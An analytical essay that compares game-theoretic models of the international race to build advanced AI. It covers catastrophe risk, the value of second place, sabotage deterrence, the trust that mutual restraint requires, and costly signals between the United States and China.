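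Others think second place is worth much more. Roussel and colleagues note that Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum have challenged the assumption that winning brings a decisive advantage. Abraham and colleagues mention that a lagging developer might benefit from the leader's work, and that China may care more about using AI models widely than about building the most advanced ones. The relevant evidence for B is therefore evidence about how quickly followers can copy a leader, and whether the leader could turn its advantage into military power before they catch up.

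The speed gained by cutting safety determines x. Roussel and colleagues treat safety as a tax on capability, since tests and staged releases slow development. Modellers usually assume the size of this slowdown without measuring it. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which is about how AI models play an idealised race between companies, an unsafe move takes a company 1.5 times as far as a safe one. If each country's chance of winning the RAND game is proportional to its speed, a racer that is 1.5 times as fast leaves its restrained rival with a 40% chance, so g falls to 8. That is below c = 10, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Under the same assumption, a racer would have to be three times as fast for x to be 0.25. Abraham and colleagues point out that small accidents could cause a public backlash that stalls development, so cutting safety might even slow a country down.

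People argue most about the size of the shared risk, but they often discuss only its probability. Ash says that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". The philosophy teacher replies that it depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. In that post's model, the better choice switches from racing to restraint at a 50% chance of catastrophe if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, but at 10% if it is nine times as bad. So two people can agree on the odds and still disagree about racing because one minds the catastrophe more.

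Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. In one analysis of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. In the RAND game, a 15% risk brings c to its switching value of 20 if a state would lose about 133 in a catastrophe, or one and two-thirds times the difference between first and second place.

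But these surveys asked about the danger of advanced AI in general, while c is the extra danger of building it in a hurry. A researcher who thinks catastrophe is 15% likely at any speed should set c to zero. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, wrote in TIME in 2023 that several factors could change the game, including how much a slower pace improves safety.

The danger that a second racer adds, c2 − c1, gets less attention, though it decides whether a state should join a race that has already started. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) introduces commissioned papers on whether the greatest risks come from the uncertain period before AGI or from the race itself. Someone who blames the race itself has reason to expect c2 − c1 to be large, while someone who thinks the technology is about equally dangerous however many states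 are rushing to build it should expect it to be small.

We can't settle these disputes by inferring that racing pays from the fact that both countries are racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares that inference to watching chess champions play aggressively and concluding that they are in a chess tournament. If all the prizes are for checkers, the champions are making a mistake. Even if neither state is mistaken, they could be racing because they are in a prisoner's dilemma, or because they are in a stag hunt and each expects the other to race.

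### Where the procedure goes wrong

The procedure is no use if someone chose the payoffs to produce the answer. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4 and gives racing alone the top score of 4. That ranking makes racing the dominant strategy, so it already contains the post's conclusion that AGI is a permanent prisoner's dilemma. The post later acknowledges that the 4 assumes a state can race and still control what it builds. If racing makes losing control more likely, according to the post, the game starts to turn into a stag hunt.

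A formula can have the same problem. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Because the formula leaves out catastrophe, no level of risk could make a state hold back. It also doesn't guarantee a prisoner's dilemma. If two equally matched states race, both gain capability, and they end up less secure than under mutual restraint only if the multiple is greater than 1. If it is less than 1, both prefer racing to mutual restraint.

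Other papers assume which game applies. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models behave, labels capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and brinkmanship as chicken. These labels are reasonable for a test, whose designers need to know which game each scenario represents, but they aren't evidence about which game real states are in.

Another mistake is to change one quantity when several would change together. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that racing to superintelligence makes strategic sense only if it would give the winner a decisive military advantage, which is also when the risks of war and loss of control are greatest. Suppose an analyst in the running example concludes that AGI will be more powerful than expected and raises A from 100 to 200. With everything else fixed, g rises from 20 to 45 and the case for racing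 looks much stronger. But if the extra power also raises c from 10 to 60, the game becomes a stag hunt.

Progress in AI safety can mislead an analyst in the same way. If better safety methods reduce c from 30 to 10, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, which suggests that safety research encourages racing by making it less dangerous. But better methods might also be quicker to apply, so that a state gains less speed by skipping them. If they raise x to 0.4, g falls to 8 and the game is still a stag hunt. Before changing a number, an analyst should ask what else would probably change with it.

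The procedure also can't find assumptions about choices left out of the table, such as sabotage. Suppose a state can keep to the safe pace and give up 5 in payoff to slow its rival down, and that this gives it the same three-in-four chance of winning as racing would. Against a restrained rival it gets 80 − 5, or 75, which is better than the 60 it gets from mutual restraint. Neither state is hurrying, so there is no shared risk, and mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium even with c = 30. Mutual sabotage, which gives each state 55, and mutual racing are both equilibria. A higher c would discourage racing but not sabotage, which is better than restraint against a restrained rival whenever the state gives up less than g. People who disagree about restraint would then have to argue about how much a state would lose through sabotage, including the chance that it starts a war.

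As a precaution, modelers can build the model in stages and check whether each addition changes the conclusion. Root (2026) works through a series of games this way in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. The last extension adds cumulative risks, such as misuse and the spread of AGI to more states, which could create conditions for cooperation.

Allowing partial restraint can also change the result. In the stag hunt with c = 30, racing against a restrained rival gains a state 20 but adds 30 in risk, so it holds back. Suppose it can also cut safety halfway, which brings half the gain, 10, but only a quarter of the risk, 7.5, because the state drops its least useful precautions first. The state now does better by cutting safety halfway than by holding back, even though racing outright would still leave it worse off, so full mutual restraint is no longer an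 equilibrium. Roussel and colleagues allow only a complete pause or a race, arguing that governments really decide this way. They say this is partly why they found a region where the outcome depends on trust, when earlier work with a sliding scale of safety had not.

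## Why published models of the same race disagree

Researchers have been modelling the AI race for at least ten years and have reached widely different conclusions. In some models, both sides race however much they fear the result. In others, both hold back, and in one they sabotage each other. The models disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about how much worse a catastrophe is than losing, what second place is worth, and what a state can do about a rival's lead before it becomes decisive.

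### The 2016 race between teams

Several later authors build on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the paper's model, teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

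A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the "enmity" between the two teams if another team wins safely. At an enmity of 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams or more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that discovers it is behind can catch up by cutting safety, and a team with a narrow lead may then cut its own.

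A newer model supports the finding about the number of competitors. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita (not Bruce, the forecaster discussed earlier), Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modelled AI companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. As more companies enter, each puts a larger share into speed, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

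The finding about information is less secure. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, conclude that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, so knowing more about a rival should help. The two models differ in timing. Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once, so information only helps them decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change speed at any moment and respond to what they see. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes breaking ranks more attractive. Anyone who wants to know whether transparency is dangerous therefore has to ask whether states could still change course after learning the truth. (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, whose work the next section covers, also study what rivals know about each other.)

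### How much worse a catastrophe is than losing

In the 2016 model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel and colleagues drop that limit. In their model, each of two states gets 1 for winning without a catastrophe and 1 − W for losing without one, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. Both states lose C in a catastrophe, and C can be greater than 1. The chance of a catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

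The appendix gives enough detail to convert this into the usual four payoffs. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and luck plays only a small part in who wins:

| C | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2.5 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.12 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Restraint dominant |

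When C is 0, catastrophe is no worse than losing to an enemy, and these states are in a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes when C reaches about 1.6 and again at about 8.9.

Roussel and colleagues also account for luck, using a quantity they call technological uncertainty, which sets how much capability and speed decide the winner. When they double it from 0.1 to 0.2, the two switching values fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. A state has less reason to cut safety if the extra speed may not win the race.

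Restraint can be a dominant strategy in this model because the danger depends on who wins. A state that pauses while an equally matched rival races still wins about 18% of the time and then builds the AI safely, so its restraint reduces the danger even if the rival keeps racing. In the 2025 RAND model, restraint is never dominant when there is a positive gain from racing.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that firms may race even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. The danger therefore doesn't affect the firm's choice, just as c doesn't affect a country's choice in the RAND model when its rival is racing.

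The mutual pause in Roussel and colleagues' model is also unusually attractive, because somebody still builds superintelligence and it is always safe. They assign the whole 15% risk to racing, so anyone who expects a pause to remove only part of the danger would need a higher C to reach the same conclusion.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* uses a formula that subtracts a multiple of a rival's capability from a state's own and leaves out catastrophe. If the multiple is 1.5 and racing adds one unit of capability, a state gets 1 for racing alone (T), 0 if neither races (R), −0.5 if both race (P) and −1.5 if only its rival races (S). This is a prisoner's dilemma. If both states also lose 2 whenever anyone races, the payoffs become T = −1, R = 0, P = −2.5 and S = −3.5, which make a stag hunt. States that care intensely about relative power can therefore still hold back if they also care about a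 shared danger.

Even without that danger, a model in which states fear each other's progress need not end in a race. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, also subtracts rivals' capability from each developer's payoff and leaves out catastrophe. Developers can still cooperate, because they gain from a common pool of knowledge and lose access to its benefits if they cheat. But Young only sketches the proof, which relies on a theorem that assumes players observe each other perfectly, while the model's audits catch only 80% of the violations they examine.

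Fudenberg and Koh model a catastrophe in which their two firms lose all future profits, but they leave out everyone else's losses. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a steady rate. There is no risk of catastrophe while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, and the risk grows as that firm moves further above it.

Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if two evenly matched firms raced, and safety advances at half their top speed. If they keep pace with safety instead, profits grow by 5%. Both firms then prefer pacing if racing carries a steady disaster risk of more than 5% a year. This preference alone does not make pacing an equilibrium, since each might still gain by pulling ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk only racing is an equilibrium, at intermediate risk racing and pacing both are, and at high risk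 only pacing is. (These results are for strategies that depend only on the current position and not on past conduct.)

High risk can stop the race between firms even though the danger depends only on the leader. If one firm pauses, its rival takes the lead and then has its own reason to stop before it gets too far above the safety threshold. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth. In the RAND example, better safety research made the prisoner's dilemma more likely by reducing the shared danger. These results are compatible because the RAND example concerns how dangerous a hurried project is, while the model of firms concerns how long a careful developer has to wait.

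### What second place is worth, and how close the race is

The payoff for coming second affects Roussel and colleagues' result nearly as strongly as the harm from a catastrophe does. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the level of harm at which equal states can sustain a mutual pause drops from about 1.6 to 0.8. A government that expects to share in the benefits of a rival's success therefore needs only half as much fear of catastrophe to pause.

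The size of the lead is harder to interpret. Lawfare published an argument that a close race is the best time for a truce, since both superpowers could get transformative AI at about the same time and preserve the balance of power. Roussel and colleagues say that mutual racing dominates when the states are nearly level, because that is when they are most tempted to cut safety.

Their formulas support this only when C is low. With C = 2.5, W = 1 and the lower value for luck, mutual restraint is an equilibrium if the states are equal. If the leader would win 75% of the time at equal speed, both race, because the laggard won't pause and the leader won't pause while the laggard races. At 90%, the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. In this example, a truce is therefore possible between equals but not between a leader and a laggard. With C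 = 1, equals race too, so the *Lawfare* advice depends on both governments fearing catastrophe enough.

### What a rival can do before the finish

Root starts with a single game between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. He then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation might become possible only in the last version, which adds the cumulative risks described earlier. An analyst who stopped one step earlier would have reached a much bleaker conclusion.

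Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect sabotage to have nearly the opposite effect. They propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a form of deterrence in which the threat of sabotage by rivals is supposed to keep any state from making an aggressive bid for AI dominance.

The cost of sabotage can decide between these two outcomes. In the earlier sabotage example, a cost of 5 was low enough for states to sabotage even a restrained rival. The running example with c = 10 has R = 60 and P = 50. If sabotage has a cost of 25 there and stops a rival's hurried project, it yields 80 − 25 = 55. A state then leaves a restrained rival alone but sabotages a racing one, because 55 is better than the 50 from racing back. The racer gets 40 and would have done better to hold back.

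At the higher cost, mutual restraint survives even with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, as long as each state can detect a race in time to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues stress how easy sabotage would be, but if it were too easy, their deterrent could turn into Root's equilibrium.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat of sabotage is not credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. If that is right, a state would find sabotage too dangerous to attempt, and its rival would doubt the threat too much to be deterred by it. That would undermine both Root's first result and the case for deterrence.

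In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman also consider open attack. A state that is falling behind might strike before its rival builds superintelligence, because it could see that as a threat to its existence. They admit that Chinese policy is hard to predict, and that China might not attack if it thought it could win the race. Still, they conclude that mutual restraint is in every state's interest because of the danger of war.

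The danger of war makes mutual racing worse than mutual restraint, but in a stag hunt each state must also prefer mutual restraint (R) to racing alone (T). Katzke and Futerman's argument supports that preference if a state that has stopped building superintelligence would still attack one that hasn't, because racing alone would then risk war.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite verdict by considering what happens after the race. The comparison is with a nuclear first strike, which is worthwhile only if the gain from a successful strike exceeds

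V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the loss from the attempt itself. With π = 0.5, D = 100 and I = 10, a strike is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds 120. If D doubles, the gain must exceed 220, so the fear of retaliation makes a strike less attractive. In this model of the AGI race, by contrast, a leader that controls its AGI dominates its rival completely and faces no retaliation. If the leader loses control, both are ruined.

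In Katzke and Futerman's model, the laggard attacks while the leader is still building its AI, when the laggard's weapons still work. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a laggard would notice in time and could do enough damage.

*Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a later RAND paper published in October 2026, also separates the fear of catastrophe from the desire to win. In its model, states first decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, they comply with a restraint arrangement, race openly or cheat in secret. The risk of causing a catastrophe partly deters a state that would share in it, but a state that cheats only to finish first has to be deterred by the fear of detection. That fear deters less as AGI appears closer, because little time remains to punish cheating.

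### The models side by side

The table gives the conditions under which Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly's verdict in *Just Security* would hold in a single round.

| Model | Players and choices | Payoffs | Who bears a catastrophe | Value of second place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Several teams; any safety level from 0 to 1 | 1 for a safe win, 0 for a disaster | All teams | 1 minus enmity | More teams, enmity or information can increase the danger |
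| *The Manhattan Trap* | Rival states; race to superintelligence or hold back | Security, set against war and loss of control | All states involved | Bad enough that a laggard might attack | Mutual restraint is in every state's interest |
| *Some Simple Economics of AGI* | Rival states; restrain or race | Own capability minus a multiple of the rival's | Nobody, since the formula omits it | Falls as the rival's lead grows | Both race |
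| Roussel and colleagues | Two states; pause or race | 1 for a safe win, −C for a catastrophe | Both states | 1 − W | Both race, both pause, either of these, or only the laggard races |
| Root | United States and China; cooperate or sabotage, with preemptive strikes added later | Economic growth at first, then security too | Enters only in the last version | Exposure to the leader's new weapons in later versions | Mutual sabotage; cooperation possible once cumulative risks count |
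| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms; any speed, changed at any time | Profits that rise with own capability and fall with the rival's | Both firms, through lost profits | Lower profits, with a chance to catch up | Racing at low risk, pacing at high risk, either in between |
| Martin and Kelly | United States and China; restrain or race | R must be at least as high as T | A lone racer must bear enough of it, if fear of catastrophe is what lowers T | The higher it is, the easier the verdict is to defend | Mutual restraint is rational for each state |

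### What evidence bears on the assumptions

Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see a loss of control as harmful. They cite a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll that year in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. They also cite government action, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit.

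This is good evidence of public concern, but weaker evidence about what governments would give up. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in September 2026 he called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Yet later that month his government agreed with China to set up a dialogue on the risks of superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. China's account of the meeting said AI must remain under human control. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements include no verification or enforcement. The arrangements suggest that both governments recognise a common danger, but not that either would put C above its switching value.

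W measures the difference between winning and losing when both outcomes are safe, and the evidence for its size is mostly public statements. *The New Indian Express* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, and treats this as setting W at its maximum. But Bessent might instead be expressing fear of what China would do with a lead, or he might be making a case for American spending. Better evidence would be how long past leads in AI lasted and whether the leader gained anything that its rivals couldn't soon copy.

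Evidence about detection and sabotage would be more concrete, because inspectors and engineers can test parts of it. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. *The New Indian Express* is more doubtful. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. From outside, a data centre training a new AI model looks like one answering users' questions. That is a strong objection to satellite monitoring, but a weaker one to audits inside the building.

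### From payoffs to predictions

Several of these authors go from deriving what follows under their assumed payoffs to predicting what states will do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* goes furthest. It defines security as relative capability and concludes that geopolitical rivalry locks the world into a high-risk equilibrium. At most, its formula shows that states with these preferences would race. The formula itself provides no evidence that Washington or Beijing has them, or that either ignores catastrophe.

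Hendrycks and colleagues describe deterrence as an existing regime in which rivals respond to any bid for dominance with sabotage. That requires governments to notice the bid, agree on what it is and accept the risk of retaliation. Root promises in the summary to determine the "most likely actions" in each game. But finding an equilibrium doesn't by itself show that real players are likely to reach it.

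Roussel and colleagues are more careful, stating that their framework identifies which outcomes are stable and does not predict what the other player will do. They then use polls and summits to argue that a moratorium in each state's interest may be closer than people assume. This is a forecast about preferences, and it depends on the polls, not the game.

Newspaper writers can leave out these qualifications when they apply a model to policy. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that American developers slow down while Washington tightens controls on chip exports to China. *The New Indian Express* calls this a case of Subversion, the outcome in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. According to the newspaper, in Roussel and colleagues' model Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips.

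According to the formulas, a wider lead would not persuade the laggard to stop, but a leader might still want one because it makes both a laggard victory and a catastrophe less likely. In the example with C = 2.5, a laggard that would win 10% of the time at equal speed wins 33% of the time if it races while the leader pauses. If chip controls cut its chance at equal speed to 2%, it wins only 8% of the time by racing. The chance of a catastrophe falls from about 5% to just over 1%, even though the leader still pauses and the laggard still races.

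## How much trust restraint needs and which signals can supply it

Two governments in a stag hunt can agree on the prize, the speed gained by cutting safety and the size of the danger, and still disagree about whether to race, because they have different estimates of how likely the other is to hold back.

Let p be the probability, in state A's view, that B will restrain. A expects pR + (1 − p)S if it restrains and pT + (1 − p)P if it races. Restraint is at least as good as racing when p is at least

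q = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

Here P − S is what A loses by trusting a rival that races, and R − T is what it loses by racing against a rival that would have held back. In the running example with c = 30, these are 20 and 10, so q is 20/30, or two-thirds. A government that is only 60% sure its rival will hold back therefore does better to race, even though it would much prefer that both hold back.

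In the RAND model, P − S equals g, the gain from racing, and R − T equals c − g, so q is g/c. With g at 20, a state needs to be 80% sure that its rival will show restraint if it puts the risk, c, at 25, but only 50% sure if it puts c at 40. As c falls towards 20, q rises towards 100%. Below 20 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and a state does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will show restraint.

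Evidence that AI is dangerous can therefore make up for a lack of trust, but only if both governments accept it. If A puts the risk at 60 and B puts it at 25, A needs to be only 33% sure that B will show restraint, while B still needs to be 80% sure that A will.

The trust that restraint needs, q, falls as catastrophe gets worse, but how fast it falls depends on the model. In the RAND model, doubling c halves q. In the formulas that Roussel and colleagues use, q falls faster. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with little luck, q is about 61% when a catastrophe is 2.5 times as bad as winning is good, and about 20% when it is five times as bad. The fall is steeper because a state that pauses in their model can still win even if its rival races.

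A state also has to be confident that its rival trusts it enough to act on good intentions. Suppose A is 80% sure that B prefers mutual restraint, and 80% sure that a B with that preference would trust A enough to act on it. If a B without that preference always races, A's estimate that B will restrain is only 64%, just short of the two-thirds it needs. Both states might therefore race even though both want restraint.

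### What a signal has to cost

A state that plans to cheat can promise restraint as easily as one that doesn't. A costly signal is an action with drawbacks that a sincere state will accept but an insincere one will not.

Suppose both states know that B estimates the shared risk at 30. A's estimate is either 30 or 10, and B can't tell which. A is sincere and wants mutual restraint if its estimate is 30, but would exploit a restrained B if its estimate is 10. B will race unless A first sends a signal that lowers A's payoff by k.

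- A sincere A gets P = 30 without the signal, because both race. With it, both restrain and A gets 60 − k. It will pay up to 30.
- An exploiter gets P = 50 without the signal. With it, B restrains, the exploiter races, and it gets 70 − k. It will pay up to 20.

B can learn which kind of state it faces only from a signal that lowers the sender's payoff by between 20 and 30. If the loss is smaller, the other kind of state would gain by imitating the signal, and if it is larger, neither kind would send it.

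In RAND's formulas, the most a sincere state will pay is R − P, which equals c, and the most an exploiter will pay is T − P, which equals g. The same two quantities therefore determine how much trust restraint needs and which signals can supply it:

| Shared risk as sincere states see it (c) | Trust needed (g/c) | Cost of a signal that works |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 20 to 25 |
| 30 | 67% | 20 to 30 |
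| 40 | 50% | 20 to 40 |
| 60 | 33% | 20 to 60 |

When c is only slightly above g, states need signals most, because restraint requires almost complete trust. Signals are also hardest to find then, because a signal's cost must fall within a very narrow range.

However, B can restrain without proof that A is sincere. Suppose B starts out believing there is a one-in-three chance that A is sincere, which is equivalent to four sincere versions of A out of 12. If all four send the signal and two of the eight exploiters copy them, four of the six signallers are sincere. Seeing the signal therefore raises B's belief to two-thirds, which is just enough for B to restrain.

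The example makes several assumptions that real governments may not meet. One is that only B is uncertain, while A knows what B wants and how B will respond. If A thinks there is only an even chance that B will respond with restraint, and can see the response before choosing its own pace, the signal is worth half as much to either kind of A, and the range that works falls to between 10 and 15.

The same arithmetic applies if B deliberately responds less often. *Trust Cooperation and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* models two states and finds that readily returning cooperation gives hostile rivals a strong reason to cooperate for show, which makes a rival's cooperation weaker evidence of its intentions. Reciprocating more slowly makes the signals more informative but gives up short-term cooperation.

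Both states must also be able to see how much A gives up to send the signal. If A gives up something worth 25 and B thinks it was worth 15, B learns nothing, because an exploiter would have given up 15. B must also treat the signal as meaningful, because if B ignores all signals, A has no reason to send one and both states keep racing.

Finally, the signal in the example costs both kinds of state the same. One that costs an exploiter more can be much cheaper for a sincere state. Opening a laboratory to visitors might cost 5 for a government with nothing to hide and 25 for one with a secret programme inside. (Visits can also catch later violations, which is a separate benefit.)

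### Reassurance in small steps

Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) presents the best-known model of how states that distrust each other can build trust. In the model, trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd applies it to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, for example, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops.

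In Kydd's model, neither state knows what the other wants, and each can signal its intentions by cooperating. The states play two rounds with different stakes. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes the model in detail.

Suppose each state thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is sincere. They play the first round for half the usual stakes and the second for full stakes. A sincere state restrains in the second round only if both restrained in the first.

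If a sincere state restrains in the first round, it loses 10 against an exploiter, which races, and gains 5 against another sincere state. The other state has a one-in-three chance of being sincere, so restraint loses 5 on average in that round. But it also gives the state a one-in-three chance of reaching mutual restraint in the second round, which is worth 30 more than mutual racing. This adds 10 on average, so the state gains 5 overall by restraining.

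An exploiter that restrains in the first round loses 10 against another exploiter and 5 against a sincere state, an average of about 8.3. In return, it gets a one-in-three chance to exploit a trusting rival in the second round. Exploiting that rival yields 20 more than mutual racing, so the chance is worth about 6.7. The exploiter therefore does better to race immediately, which reveals that it is an exploiter.

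With these numbers, the first round separates the two kinds of state if its stakes are between 40% and 100% of the second round's. If there is only a one in ten chance that the other state is sincere, the range is roughly 11% to 18%. The range narrows as trust falls but never disappears, which is why Kydd concluded in a later book that sincere states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with."

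That conclusion contradicts offensive realism, the theory that states can almost never be confident of one another's intentions and must assume the worst. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory with 321 participants, almost all undergraduates. They paired participants at random, gave each one either stag hunt payoffs ("benign") or prisoner's dilemma payoffs ("hostile"), and told them only the odds that their partner was benign. Participants played for up to a dollar in the second round, and the first-round stakes were between 0.2 and 2 times the second-round stakes.

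People responded to the stakes in the direction Kydd predicted. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the first-round cooperative moves when the stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

But they cooperated much less than the model predicts. Even at the best stakes, only slightly more than 40% of benign pairs cooperated in the second round. When each player had a two-in-three chance of being benign, the figure peaked at 54%, although the model predicts 100%. Initial distrust also did more harm than Kydd's conclusion suggests. When the chance was one in three, between 60% and 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes.

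Some players were too suspicious. Benign players declined to cooperate in the first round 43% of the time, even when cooperating was the rational choice. Those who declined were also worse at judging a partner who had cooperated. They guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

The experiment's participants were students playing for a dollar, and Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that experienced policymakers might behave more rationally. Still, the experiment gives a reason to treat the calculated ranges as optimistic, because a signal that should convince a perfectly rational rival may not convince a real one.

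Building trust in small steps is also difficult in an AI rivalry, because it takes time and requires a small first step. Two states could, for instance, begin by sharing safety tests and later agree to limit their largest training runs. If AGI seems only months away, they may not have time for a second step.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

States are uncertain about what a rival can do as well as what it wants. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that more openness about capabilities can make a disaster either more or less likely.

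Their model extends the 2016 race between teams to two states and adds luck, so the faster state doesn't always win. A quantity called decisiveness, m, determines how much a lead matters. If one state's capability minus its safety level is 0.1 higher than its rival's, it wins about 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. Making capabilities public reduces the pressure to cut safety when the states turn out to be far apart, because cutting it won't change who wins. But it increases the pressure when they turn out to be close, since a small gain in speed could decide the race.

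The danger of a close race is clearest when the slightest lead guarantees victory. If enmity is 0.9, meaning that losing is nearly as bad as a disaster, a leader whose capability is 0.9 higher than its rival's can be perfectly safe. With a lead of 0.45 it accepts a 50% risk of disaster, and with a lead of 0.09 it accepts a 90% risk.

When luck matters more, a competitor gains less by cutting safety, so even close rivals become more careful. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. If so, openness about capabilities helps most early and could do harm late.

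The paper illustrates these effects with four historical cases. In the 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States couldn't check this, believed it was far behind, and rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented that race. With Sputnik, accurate information had the opposite effect. The launch publicly demonstrated a real Soviet capability when the two countries were close, and the space race followed. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a regional race. Most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

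The cases, one for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private knowledge, show that the model can describe history, but they hardly test it. Countries stay out of nuclear races for many reasons, including protection by an ally.

The model seems to contradict *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib 2025), a *Lawfare* article that argues for a truce when the race is close. Goldstein and Salib imagine a footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a lead of nine and a half miles out of ten might want to run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race.

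But the runners can cancel the race together, whereas the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model can only choose how carefully to run it. If both arguments are right, learning that a race is close makes a truce more valuable and the lack of one more dangerous. A government that plans to reveal how close it is should therefore try to have an agreement ready.

Goldstein and Salib propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory, open enough for each country to be sure that the other has nothing better. That openness would reveal what both countries are doing as well as what they can do. Fudenberg and Koh's case for openness also depends on seeing what a rival is doing in time to respond. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose only once, so they can't use information to enforce a bargain.

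### Would an insincere actor have paid?

The incident-reporting channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 places very little burden on either country, since neither has to slow down or submit to verification. A government that planned to race would have accepted it too, so neither country can infer much about the other's intentions from it. The channel might still prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack.

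Dario Amodei's call that month for a slowdown also required no sacrifice in itself. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. A company that expected its rivals to slow down first could have said the same thing.

Anthropic also made a more substantial offer. It committed on its own to embedded third-party evaluators, meaning outside testers who work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

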